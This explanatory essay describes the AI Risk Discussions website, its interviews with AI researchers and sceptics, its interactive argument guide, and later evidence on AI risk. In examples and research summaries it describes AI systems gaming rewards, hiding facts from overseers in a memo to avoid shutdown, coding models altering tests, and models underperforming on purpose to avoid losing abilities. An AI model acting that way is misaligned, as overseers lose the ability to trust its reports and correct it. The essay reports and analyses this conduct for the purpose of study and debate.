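# The AI Risk Discussions website and Lukas Trötzmüller's interactive guide to researchers' arguments

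## The two sets of interviews in 2022

AI Risk Discussions is a website about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and what AI researchers think of them. It opened in February 2023 and presents 97 interviews that Vael Gates had held with researchers a year earlier. Its main feature is an interactive guide written by Lukas Trötzmüller. On the guide's linked pages, readers see an argument for risk, agree or pick an objection, and can then read a reply to that objection. The guide builds mostly on Gates's interviews, as Trötzmüller and Gates explained in *AI Safety Arguments* (2023). It also draws on 22 interviews that Trötzmüller held with people who doubted the case for worrying about AI.

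Gates's background is in cognitive science. Stanford's short biography, *Vael Gates*, lists a 2021 doctorate in neuroscience from UC Berkeley, with work on computational models of how people collaborate, and then a fellowship year at two Stanford centres, HAI (for AI) and CISAC (for international security). The interviews date from that year. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), they were done because society knew little about how the people who develop AI see its benefits and risks.

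Trötzmüller is an entrepreneur who was president of EA Austria in 2021 and co-founded a group in Graz. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. By 2022, many members saw AI safety as one of the most important causes, but many others did not.

### AGI, alignment and instrumental incentives

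Both sets of interviews focused on three ideas, one of which was artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Gates's interviews, AGI meant a system with the mental abilities to do every job that people now do, whether or not anyone chooses to give it those jobs. Gates's usual example was an AI that could run a company as its chief executive.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Gates (2022) illustrated it with a boat-racing game called Coast Runners in a Stanford talk, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*. The designers wanted the boat to win races but trained it to collect points. The boat found a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing and circled there collecting them, which earned more points than racing. This mismatch is harmless in a game, but Gates expected it to be harder to fix in a system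 that acts in the real world, because human values are hard to write down and differ between people, cultures and centuries.

If an AI system misbehaves, the natural response is to switch it off and fix it, but this might fail because of instrumental incentives. A system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, since both help it reach the goal. Gates borrowed an example from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose coffee-fetching robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The robot could work this out by planning, without any fear of death. If a very capable system reasoned that way, its makers might get only one chance to give it the right goal. The argument concludes that this poses an existential risk, by which Gates meant the death of all humanity. Gates presented every step as conditional. The incentive might not arise at all in a system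 that doesn't plan well enough, and in June 2022 Gates told the audience that nothing of the kind happened in the systems of the day.

### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

The 97 researcher interviews come from two studies. Between 2 February and 4 March 2022, Gates interviewed 86 people for an academic study under ethics-board rules. All 86 had submitted papers to the 2021 editions of NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The other 11 interviews were a separate project, which Gates released in May as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022). Six of those 11 people had also submitted papers to the conferences, bringing the total to 92. The remaining five were recommended to Gates, who wanted their opinions on safety. They were mostly senior people at particular organisations and had thought about alignment far more than the other interviewees.

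Gates recruited the conference authors by cold email, paid them, and talked with each for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. The email asked for views on AI and the future of the field but did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid mainly attracting people who already had opinions about those risks. The site's *Interviews* page describes the 92 as "randomly selected", which can be true only of the invitations. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people contacted replied, and that those who did tended to be sociable, have time, or want the money.

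The conversations followed a loose script. Gates first asked what the researcher worked on, then what excited and worried them most about AI, and then what the world would look like in 50 years or more. Most researchers had never thought that far ahead. Gates then asked the three core questions, on AGI, alignment and instrumental incentives, giving a short speech before each. If time allowed, Gates also asked whether the researcher had heard of AI safety or AI alignment, what would lead them to work on it, and whether the conversation had changed their mind.

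*Interview with cvgig* (2022), the transcript of a talk with an anonymous computational neuroscientist on 24 March, shows how Gates used the script. Gates described how far AI had come in the ten years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and asked whether the field would ever produce a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", and when. The neuroscientist said it was more than 50 years away and declined to be more precise, saying that every curve that later flattens out looks exponential at the start.

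Gates then asked the neuroscientist to suppose that the CEO AI existed. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, to try not to run out of money, not to exploit people and to avoid side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a mathematical target that a machine can optimise. Gates presented the argument that a very capable AI will therefore pursue something slightly different from what its makers intended, and that the difference is dangerous. The neuroscientist agreed completely and added a reason of their own, which was that a society or a company could hardly agree on what the target should be.

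As a safeguard, the last step requires people to approve the CEO AI's big plans, and the AI writes them a one-page memo on each. The AI has far more information than fits on a page, and it notices that when the memo includes certain facts, the readers shut it down and its plan for profit fails. It leaves those facts out because doing so helps it reach its goal, even though no one gave it a wish to survive. The neuroscientist was less sure about this step. They said everything depended on the objective, and that it seemed ridiculous to give a company's chief executive the goal of profit instead of people's happiness. They granted that simple objectives have bad consequences in large systems. At the end, they said they had not changed their mind about anything.

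The example makes the abstract argument easy to picture by setting it in an office, and one reader of the transcripts thought it deserved wider use with technical audiences. It also assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute, since the CEO AI already plans many steps ahead and has a model of the people watching it. Someone who says "valid" to the memo story may be agreeing only that such a machine would behave that way if it existed.

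Gates often argued back when an interviewee objected. When the neuroscientist doubted that larger models alone would lead to general intelligence, Gates cited surprising results from OpenAI and DeepMind. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, because the relationship between the two people affects how openly they talk, however good the arguments are. This approach makes the transcripts richer than a questionnaire, but it also makes any count of the answers harder to interpret. The researchers split over both the alignment and the incentives argument while talking to a friendly person who believed both arguments. Gates also dropped some questions when an interviewee seemed unlikely to have patience for them.

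The group was young and mostly academic. It included 38 PhD students and three full professors. About 68% worked only in academia and 22% only in industry, 90% were men, and 57 of the 97 worked in the United States. The median h-index was 8, meaning a typical member had eight papers with at least eight citations each. The interviews are therefore decent evidence of what early-career machine learning researchers thought, or at least those willing to talk to a stranger, and weaker evidence about the people who decide what the large AI companies build. Familiarity with alignment seems to have varied by workplace. Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind knew about it and that, unsurprisingly, people in start-ups and applied work did not.

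The timing also matters because Gates finished interviewing before the papers in April and May 2022 that introduced PaLM, a large language model from Google, and Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and some researchers mentioned the war. Gates thought it might have affected their sense of how stable the world was.

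### Trötzmüller's interviews with sceptics

In July 2022, Trötzmüller published *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), which reports the results of 22 conversations with fellow effective altruists. He recruited through the effective altruism forum on Reddit, the movement's Facebook group and two of its Slack channels. He screened people by asking whether the development of general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and whether effective altruists overrate AI safety as a cause. He interviewed only those who answered no to the first question or yes to the second.

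The interviewees had some exposure to AI safety, but seldom much. Six in ten had spent 50 hours or less in total reading, thinking or talking about it, and 55% did not work with AI. Trötzmüller had spent about 150 hours and believed there was a substantial risk of extinction from AGI this century. He found only a few of the arguments convincing, and his own view changed little.

Trötzmüller did not count how often each argument came up. Several points under one heading may come from a single person, so the length of a list doesn't show how common the view is. He had planned to give figures for the two screening questions, but people who set out to discuss whether the cause was overrated kept returning to how large the risk was, and he could not separate the answers. The write-up still has two parts, one for doubts about the risk itself and one for doubts about the priority that effective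 altruists give it.

In the first part, one interviewee argued that general intelligence requires more than learning statistical patterns, as systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, do. The interviewee thought it also requires something that evolution supplied and nobody has identified. In this view, progress in learning patterns doesn't show that researchers are close to finding the missing ingredient, and people who worried about AI in 2022 were in about the same position as people who worried when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

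Another interviewee objected to Russell's coffee robot argument. This person said that a machine learning model learns from data or simulated play, and that unless training penalizes it for being turned off, shutdown plays no part in its objective. When Trötzmüller pressed the point, the interviewee granted that an AI might carry out a plan with many steps, but denied that "don't get turned off" could be one of them in anything like current machine learning. In Russell's argument, no such penalty is needed, because a robot with the goal of fetching coffee and the ability to plan already has a reason to avoid shutdown. The interviewee did not believe that training produces such planners.

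Someone can fully agree about the risk from AI and still doubt that it should be a priority. One person compared AI safety with GiveWell, which evaluates charities and publishes reports that donors can read. AI safety seemed to offer analogies and short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger, and this person wanted to see any technical approaches researchers had. Others suspected that the whole worry originated with a few admired thinkers, or felt that the people already working on the problem were so able that no more were needed.

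Readers of the post questioned the sample. Trötzmüller's invitation had asked for people who believed that AI safety "gets too much attention and is overblown", and one commenter, Vaidehi Agarwalla, wondered whether the wording had skewed the group. He replied that the sample was biased in many ways and that he had wanted variety rather than a representative sample. Denise Melchin thought that anyone looking for good arguments should have gone to people who knew the subject better. She did think the mixed group was useful for people who explain AI safety to newcomers, which was the use Trötzmüller had in mind.

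### A Skeptical Science for AI risk

Some of the sceptics Trötzmüller met had reasoned their way to their position carefully. Others relied on points that people had already answered convincingly, but had never come across the answers. He concluded that the answers should be easier to find, and proposed a public library of arguments modelled on the climate website Skeptical Science. In May, a reader of Gates's first transcripts had asked for something similar, a list of researchers' common arguments with counterarguments and replies to those. Gates had said that further work would touch on it.

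Skeptical Science began in 2007. The site has more than 250 rebuttals of climate myths such as "it's cooling", written at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, according to *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions* (Cook, Winkler and colleagues, 2026). Trötzmüller particularly liked the different levels.

A commenter named Marshall doubted that the Skeptical Science model would work for AI risk. That site exists largely to rebut misinformation, and it can do so because climate scientists agree that people are causing the warming. Marshall asked whether experts agreed to the same degree about existential risk from AI, and whether anyone had thoroughly refuted the sceptics' strongest arguments. If either answer was no, Marshall thought more groundwork should come first, perhaps further interviews to find out which arguments people's views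 depended on, or a debate in plain language between prominent sceptics and proponents.

Eli Rose answered the first question by saying that there is no such consensus. In Rose's view, AI risk is not a field of study in the way that climate science is, so it is unclear who would count as an expert. Rose thought technical AI researchers might be the best candidates but were still poor ones, because they work to make progress on particular problems, and forecasting where all that progress leads is a different skill. Marshall agreed, adding that a campaign to educate sceptics suits a mature field with high consensus, while a young field gains more from engaging with them. Another commenter suggested putting the points and counterpoints on Kialo, a web tool for mapping debates.

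Marshall's objection is a good one, and Rose's reply strengthens it. If technical researchers are poor judges of the question, their doubts count for less, but so would their agreement. A collection of rebuttals then has only the quality of each rebuttal to support it. The objection is a stronger argument against filing one side's arguments under "myths" than against collecting the arguments at all.

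Consensus may not help a rebuttal site much anyway. Between November 2021 and July 2025, Cook and colleagues asked visitors how much they agreed with one climate fact or myth before and after reading a rebuttal, and 6,261 people answered both times. Belief in the myths fell slightly, but so did agreement with the facts, and the overall change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Of those who started with an inaccurate answer, 7.2% finished with an accurate one. Even that may overstate the site's effect, since the study had no comparison group and people who start near the bottom of a scale have more room to move up than down. The median visit lasted one minute. Nearly half the visitors were fully convinced before they read the rebuttal, and Cook and colleagues suspect, without data to confirm it, that many of them had come for material to persuade other people.

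## The website of February 2023 and how its guide works

Trötzmüller posted the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 February 2023 and asked readers to try it. A post about the report followed on 2 February. The guide and the report were both parts of the new AI Risk Discussions website. Its makers wrote in their announcement, *“AI Risk Discussions” website* (2023), that they hoped people would forward the site to technical AI researchers.

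### What the site contained

The interview transcripts make up the largest part of the website. According to its *Interviews* page, 83 of the 97 researchers agreed to share theirs in anonymized form. Gates had already released 11 transcripts in May 2022, and a large group of helpers removed identifying details from the new ones. Two interviewees, the computer scientists Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later allowed Gates to publish their conversations under their names.

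The report is Maheen Shermohammed's quantitative analysis of all 97 interviews. It depends on tags, short labels attached to transcript passages so that an analyst can count similar answers. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of the tagging. A separate document gives sample quotes for the tags, which helps because some tags are imprecise. One marks the view that developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, and *Interviews* warns that the answers under it were very mixed. Outsiders can use these samples to check individual tags, but they cannot repeat the whole count because 14 of the transcripts are not public.

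Trötzmüller wrote the guide, with advice and some of the text from Gates. David Spearman and Stephen Thomas copy-edited it, and Michael Keenan built the software with Trötzmüller. The AI Safety Field Building Hub provided the funding. Field-building here means bringing more people, in this case machine learning researchers, into AI safety. Keenan also led the work on the whole site, which had two smaller pages. One listed resources, based on what machine learning researchers find compelling, and the other, "what can I do?", was for people who wanted to look further into the subject.

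A copy of the *Interviews* page survives on the personal website of Victoria Brook, executive director of Arkose, the nonprofit that later took over the AI Risk Discussions material. It lists the transcripts, the tagged quotes, the report and Gates's Stanford talk. It also lists the guide, under the name "Perspectives" and the description "Interactive Walkthrough".

### Five chapters

The guide roughly follows the order of Gates's conversations. Its chapters cover, in order, when generally capable AI systems will arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, threat models (how AI might be dangerous), and pursuing safety work.

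Trötzmüller and Gates explained in *AI Safety Arguments* that they wanted the guide to replicate the experience of being interviewed. An ordinary article covering the same objections would have been long, and most readers would have had to read answers to objections they did not have. So each chapter opens with an argument and asks whether the reader agrees. A reader who disagrees picks from several objections, each leading to a short, optional article with possible counterarguments. The reader then indicates whether the counterarguments are plausible and returns to the start of the chapter, where the other objections are still available. Readers can move on to the next chapter at any point.

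Most of the objections and replies come directly from the researcher interviews. The text was intended for AI researchers, but Trötzmüller and Gates were surprised to find that it also worked for general readers. They thought this was because most of the classical arguments for AI risk require no detailed knowledge of current systems.

They also wrote that the guide was meant to set out the common arguments and help readers understand their own views, not necessarily to convince anyone. Its structure is less neutral than that. The guide responds to readers who doubt an argument, but those who accept it at once can go on without seeing any objections. Someone who agreed with every chapter for poor reasons could finish quickly and learn very little about where the case is weak. The guide also ends its discussion of each objection with a reply from people who are worried about AI.

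Unlike the other chapters, the threat-models chapter has no counterarguments. Trötzmüller and Gates meant it as a short interlude and said they might expand it later. It therefore has no replies to people who accept that a misaligned system might pursue the wrong goal and resist being switched off, but doubt that it could cause a catastrophe. Several of the effective altruists whom Trötzmüller interviewed had this doubt. One could not see how an AI without a body would destroy even a desk. Another granted that an AI might hire people over the internet, but expected someone to discover it, and thought the AI would still have to find the money and persuade people to risk their lives. A third said that organizations with vastly greater resources would resist any plan for world domination as soon as they suspected it.

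### A reader who trusts testing

The second chapter introduces the alignment problem with the phrase "AI systems don't always do what we want", a milder claim than the argument Gates had made in the interviews. A machine learning researcher might object that testing will take care of the problem, because companies find faults and add safeguards before they release a product. *Interviews* puts this objection third in a list of five common reasons for rejecting the argument, and the guide has a page for it with an address ending in "test-before-deploying".

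The researcher picks the objection and can now read a reply. A standard reply to confidence in testing is that a capable system might behave well while people are testing it and differently afterwards. Suppose the researcher accepts that this could happen but thinks a careful company would notice the change, because it releases a system in stages and keeps watching it. In an interview, Gates could have asked how the company would notice, but the guide doesn't continue the exchange. The researcher can mark the reply as plausible or not, and then try another objection or continue to instrumental incentives.

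The researcher could answer only in a comment. Readers could comment on individual pages, but the guide displayed all the comments publicly at the end, so the next reader would see a good reply about testing only after going through the arguments. On launch night, less than five hours after Trötzmüller's post, a forum user called Tsunayoshi tried to comment on the testing page and got an error message. Gates replied within minutes, and Keenan had fixed the fault about two hours later.

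### What the answers record

As readers go through the guide, its table of contents marks where they have agreed and disagreed. The last page charts their answers and compares them with the average visitor's. Under Trötzmüller's write-up of the sceptic interviews, a reader had asked which arguments were the most common and which ones people's views really depended on. The interviews lacked counts of this kind, but the website could have collected them automatically because every visitor answers the same questions.

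It can count how often people pick an objection, but not how much their rejection of an argument depends on that objection. The researcher in the example might find the reply on testing entirely plausible and still reject the alignment argument for another reason, or might have picked testing because it was the closest option to a doubt that the guide did not cover. People also often find a reply plausible without giving up the view it was meant to counter.

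Conversations capture mixed views better than the guide does. Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the interview and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Some of them may have changed their minds while talking, and others may have accepted one version of the argument and rejected another. The transcripts include what they said in between. A visitor to the guide must choose an answer, and the comparison on the last page leaves out the reasoning.

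The average is hard to interpret without knowing which visitors it includes. Trötzmüller and Gates released the guide to the effective altruism and alignment communities first, to get feedback before sharing it more widely, so the early visitors were probably people who already read forums about AI risk. A sceptical researcher who received the link a week later and found themselves far from the average would mostly have learned that they disagreed with readers of those forums.

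Peter Slattery commented within about an hour of the launch that he liked the guide and thought the comparison made it more engaging than other presentations of the arguments. He asked for percentages on the last page and a count of the people who had completed it. Both would have made the comparison more informative. Suppose 100 people reach the alignment chapter, 30 disagree, ten of those choose the testing objection, six open the reply and three find it plausible. Those who find the reply plausible are then half of those who opened it, a tenth of those who disagreed and 3% of everyone who reached the chapter, but each percentage is based on only three people.

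Slattery also suggested asking a panel of about 100 randomly selected AI safety researchers to go through the guide every year, and reporting how their answers changed. This would have fixed much of the sampling problem, because the same known people would answer each time. His other ideas included using the guide to train newcomers to AI safety and adapting the format to find out where safety researchers disagree about each other's research agendas.

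### A website written in a Google Doc

Trötzmüller wrote the guide in a single Google Doc. Headlines separate the pages, and special code in the text defines how they connect. Software he and Keenan built converts the document into the interactive site. An author can correct a reply or add an objection by editing the document, without changing the website's code.

The software was meant to let people without web development experience present complicated arguments interactively. Nothing in it is specific to AI. Trötzmüller and Gates suggested using it for the case for biosecurity, for ethical arguments, or for an introduction to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They invited anyone with such a project to contact Trötzmüller.

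Easy editing is useful because the text's authors regarded it as unfinished, and Trötzmüller thought some of the arguments could be more solid. But editing also complicates the polling. If he rewrote the reply on testing after 50 people had called it implausible, their votes would still be about the old wording. Anyone using the votes to learn which replies work would need to count them separately for each version.

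### Compared with an argument map

The guide has less structure than a strict argument map, though some people would call it one. In a strict map, each claim is stated separately. An objection attaches to the premise it attacks, and since the objection is itself a claim, it can have its own support and rebuttals, to any depth. Kialo, the debate-mapping tool that a commenter had proposed to Trötzmüller in 2022, is built for making maps of this kind.

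One of the sceptic interviews shows why the extra depth is useful. The interviewee said that alignment would be easy as long as the AI had a core directive against harmful actions, and that the usual risk stories assume an AI without guardrails. Trötzmüller asked what would happen if someone deleted the guardrails. The interviewee answered that people would notice within some window of time, and that an "exponential takeoff", in which an AI rapidly makes itself far more capable, could not happen within that window. That one exchange moved the disagreement from how to design AI systems to how fast they could improve. The guide's format stops one step too early to show this shift. A map could link the answer to a separate claim about the speed of takeoff, with its own arguments for and against.

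A map would also show when several objections depend on the same assumption. Four interviewees assumed that people would notice trouble in time: the one who talked about guardrails, the one who expected someone to discover an AI hiring helpers, the one who expected organizations to resist a suspicious plan, and another who said that an AI trying to master the stock market would need years, during which someone would switch it off. A map could link all four objections to one claim about detection, and good evidence on that claim would bear on all of them. A guide that answers objections separately has to repeat the same point, and its readers may never see that the objections are related.

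Splitting an argument into its premises helps even without going deeper. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, does this and also uses polls. Its first argument includes the premises that humans will build AI agents, that humans won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and that the agents will be competent enough to gain power. Selected counterarguments follow. One reader who trusts testing might reject the second premise, because developers would learn from tests how to get the goals right. Another might accept it but reject the third, because developers would never release a system that failed. These views need different replies, but in the guide both readers would disagree with the alignment argument and pick testing.

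Each further level of objections and replies requires much more writing. If a chapter has five objections with one reply each, its author writes five replies. If each reply draws five new objections, the author has 25 more replies to write, and the next round takes another 125. Links between shared claims would reduce the total, but someone has to find those links and keep them accurate. *Arguments Map*, a personal project from 2026, aims to map the arguments about AI risk together with their assumptions, their sources and the relations between claims. Its author was still working on it in Obsidian, a note-taking program, and planned to turn it into a website.

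Readers also have limited time, and a typical visit to Skeptical Science was hardly long enough to read one reply. The guide at least gives a busy researcher a short route through five topics and a clear place to stop. A complete map would be more useful to people who already want to study the disagreement, but they are a much smaller group than the researchers Gates and Trötzmüller hoped to reach.

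### Compared with a question-and-answer site

Stampy, a project to build a comprehensive FAQ about AI safety, is closer to the guide in form. Trötzmüller and Gates gave its team permission to reuse their text freely. The guide's short articles are easy to reuse because an objection and its reply make sense without the rest of the chapter. The testing page could become an answer to "can't we just test AI systems before we release them?" with little rewriting.

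People come to an FAQ with a question, read the answer and leave, without first having to take a position as they do in the guide. This is convenient for someone who knows what is bothering them. The guide is better for someone who has only a vague sense that the argument is wrong, because it presents the argument first and then offers a list of objections to choose from. An FAQ is better for a doubt that doesn't fit any of the guide's five chapters, because its authors can add a question on any subject without finding a place for it in a sequence.

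## The researchers' objections, the replies and the evidence since

The report's counts of how often researchers raised the guide's objections have two weaknesses. Gates did not ask everyone every question, because some questions were added to the script late and Gates skipped others that seemed likely to frustrate a particular interviewee. The tagging was also unblinded, so whoever tagged an ambiguous remark could interpret it based on everything else the interviewee had said. Gates corrected some tags but did not check them all.

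Sorting the researchers by field was also inexact. The share of deep learning researchers who never accepted the alignment argument was 55% when they were classified by how they described their work in the interview, but 35% when they were classified by their websites and Google Scholar profiles. Small differences between groups therefore mean little.

### When generally capable AI will arrive

Gates argued that if money, talent and computing power kept flowing into AI as they had since AlexNet, AGI might follow, either from larger versions of current methods or after a change of approach. Of the 97 researchers, 73 (75%) said at some point in the interview that AGI would come. Of those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only 23 people,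 about a quarter of all interviewees, ever put AGI within 50 years.

Thirty researchers said at some point that AGI would never come, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. Nine of them also estimated when it might arrive. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these nine transcripts and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that some people moved away from "never" as they talked.

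No language-processing researcher appears in the under-50-years group, however Shermohammed sorted the fields, but there were only about a dozen such researchers. For this comparison, Shermohammed also put anyone who gave a very wide range into a separate group. This removed four people from the under-50-years group, one of whom could have worked on language. The result is still striking because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and language models then drove much of the progress that changed people's forecasts.

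Failing to see a route from current systems to AGI is good evidence that there isn't one only if researchers can usually tell what current systems will lead to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they can. Language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected steady improvement as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. The reply weakens the claim that AGI will never arrive, but it doesn't support any particular early date.

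*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares a summer 2022 survey of 738 authors from NeurIPS and ICML with an October 2023 survey of 2,778 authors from six venues. Both surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Between the surveys, the year by which the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047.

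The wording of the questions may partly explain why these dates look much earlier than the interview answers. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Gates had asked about a system that could replace all current human jobs, which is closer to the question about occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that people who are optimistic about the field are more likely to respond.

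More recent forecasts are earlier than most of the interviewees', though they vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The comparison with Gates's group is loose because the definition covers only non-physical work and the panel includes economists and policy researchers. Some forecasts have also moved later. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in February 2026 was a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, two years later than the average a year before.

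The systems the 2022 sceptics had in mind are long out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about software tasks, measured by how long each would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best result was 80% success on tasks of an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR, the group that runs this benchmark, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached the same success rate on tasks of just over three hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. An interviewee who expected progress to stall was wrong, but one who thought that running a company would take much longer than solving hard technical problems could still be right.

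Researchers also disagree about what AI still lacks. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, many of them chosen because they had worked on AI that improves AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself, but 16 transcripts include technical doubts about explosive progress. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from having good research ideas, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder to automate. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Gates's interviewees were mostly academics, which may have pushed their answers towards later dates.

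### The alignment problem

The second chapter covers the alignment argument. Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 were tagged as calling the argument valid at some point and 58 as calling it invalid, so at least 18 did both.

The first objection in the report is that developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work. This has some merit, since companies have a strong reason to build assistants that do what customers ask, and a chatbot of 2026 responds to "maximize profit but don't exploit people" far more sensibly than the boat in Coast Runners responded to its points. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay on preventing large-scale harm, rejects the objection, arguing that safety will not be solved on its own and that an "AI scientist" will not solve it either. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a more careful optimistic case, that AI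 systems about as capable as people may keep following instructions and could then help align their more capable successors. Unlike the original objection, this is a real plan, but it depends on people being able to trust those systems' work.

Other researchers argued that people are misaligned with one another too, so AI is no more dangerous than people are. Societies cope with badly motivated people partly because one person can seldom do much without others' cooperation. The comparison holds only while an AI system's power stays close to that of a person or an ordinary organization. *AI safety seems hard to measure* uses a human example to make the opposite point. King Lear had to decide how much power to give each daughter, but he had seen how they behaved only while he was still in charge. Good behaviour under someone else's control is weak evidence of how a person will behave without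 it.

King Lear's problem is also the usual reply to people who trust testing. *A Closer Look at Before and After* extends it, and argues that engineers can learn a great deal from systems too weak to take control, but need a theory of how AI minds change to apply those lessons to stronger systems, and cannot safely test that theory in advance. This is a strong reply to someone who would rely on one round of tests before release. It is weaker against gradual release, where each system is only slightly more capable than the last, so the theory has to account for less change. The argument about testing therefore depends partly on whether capabilities arrive in jumps, which researchers also dispute when forecasting AGI.

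Some interviewees expected designers to choose an objective that would not cause the problem. Stuart Russell warned, in an argument Grace and colleagues summarized for their respondents, that a highly capable system will carry out a request literally even when people meant something else. In 2022, people making either argument often assumed that engineers would write down a goal by hand. Developers of language models instead train them largely on human writing and on ratings of their answers. This supports the objection, since nobody has to turn human values into a formula. It also creates a new difficulty, because developers do not directly choose what a model learns from the ratings. A model rewarded when raters like its answers may learn to please them, even with false answers.

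The fifth objection, probably the best of the five, is that perfect alignment is unnecessary. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* defends something close to it, describing alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" and arguing that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If this is right, a slight mismatch between a system's goal and its designers' intentions need not be fatal. That would still leave open how large a mismatch people could survive and how they would measure it before it mattered. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes a similar middle position, calling an AI takeover plausible but rejecting the claim that it is more than 98% likely.

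Some researchers accepted much of the argument but worried more about other risks. In the discussion after these questions, 17 said that misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. A much larger survey from June and July 2024 found a similar pattern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. About 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

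This need not contradict Grace and colleagues, whose 2023 respondents gave a median 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news. Over half of the people they asked about Russell's argument also thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities because the question treats them as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. But an open question records only people's top worry, not how seriously they take the second or third.

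### Instrumental incentives

Of the 91 researchers who responded to the argument that capable systems will have reasons to avoid shutdown, 55 called it valid at some point and 51 called it invalid, so at least 15 said both. The most common objection was that nobody would design an AGI's loss function, the formula that training minimizes, in a way that created such incentives. The other common objection was that people or other AI systems would provide oversight.

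Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used Gates's material to find out how common such views are. Field had Claude extract the objections from 42 of the interviews, turned the main ones into nine statements, and put them to 111 AI experts. About 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. The beliefs formed clusters, and people who thought AIs could always be turned off also tended to see future AIs as tools without goals and to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

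Only 21% of these experts were at least fairly familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", the usual name for this argument. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with the term correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, and the sample included safety researchers from a fellowship, who would be both familiar with the term and worried. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, in some cases by Russell, and found no clear change in their views.

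Sceptics can also cite Grace and colleagues' survey, which asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

The behavior of language models provides evidence on both objections. Some coding models, when asked to fix a program, have altered the tests meant to check the fix. In experiments, some models have deliberately done badly on a test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities.

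Neither company meant to train this behaviour, so "we won't design it that way" is a weak assurance. OpenAI found that the problem grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but could not find the exact cause. Its finding also counts against the hope that AI systems will help align their successors, since that would require them to do safety research honestly.

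The underperformance resembles Gates's story of the one-page memo, because the model hides something to avoid interference. But the experimenters had shown the model the threat, so the result is weak evidence about how often models do this in ordinary use. It is also mixed evidence on oversight, because people caught the behaviour, but in a test they had designed to find it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case for oversight than the 2022 interviewees did, because their argument does not depend on a good loss function or on AI staying weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an organization will not give a system important decisions until it has handled less important ones reliably. A system that takes instructions too literally, or pursues a goal whatever the consequences, would fail at the less important decisions first. They compare AI to electricity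 and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because organizations change slowly, even when capabilities improve fast.

This answers the CEO AI story well. No board would give full control of a company to a system without a record of smaller successes, and building that record takes time. The argument is less reassuring about the AI companies themselves, which can use a new model internally before any customer or regulator has seen it. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would do little to slow that use. King Lear's problem also applies, since a system may behave well in minor roles because it has little power there, although a long record across many roles is much better evidence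 than a single test.

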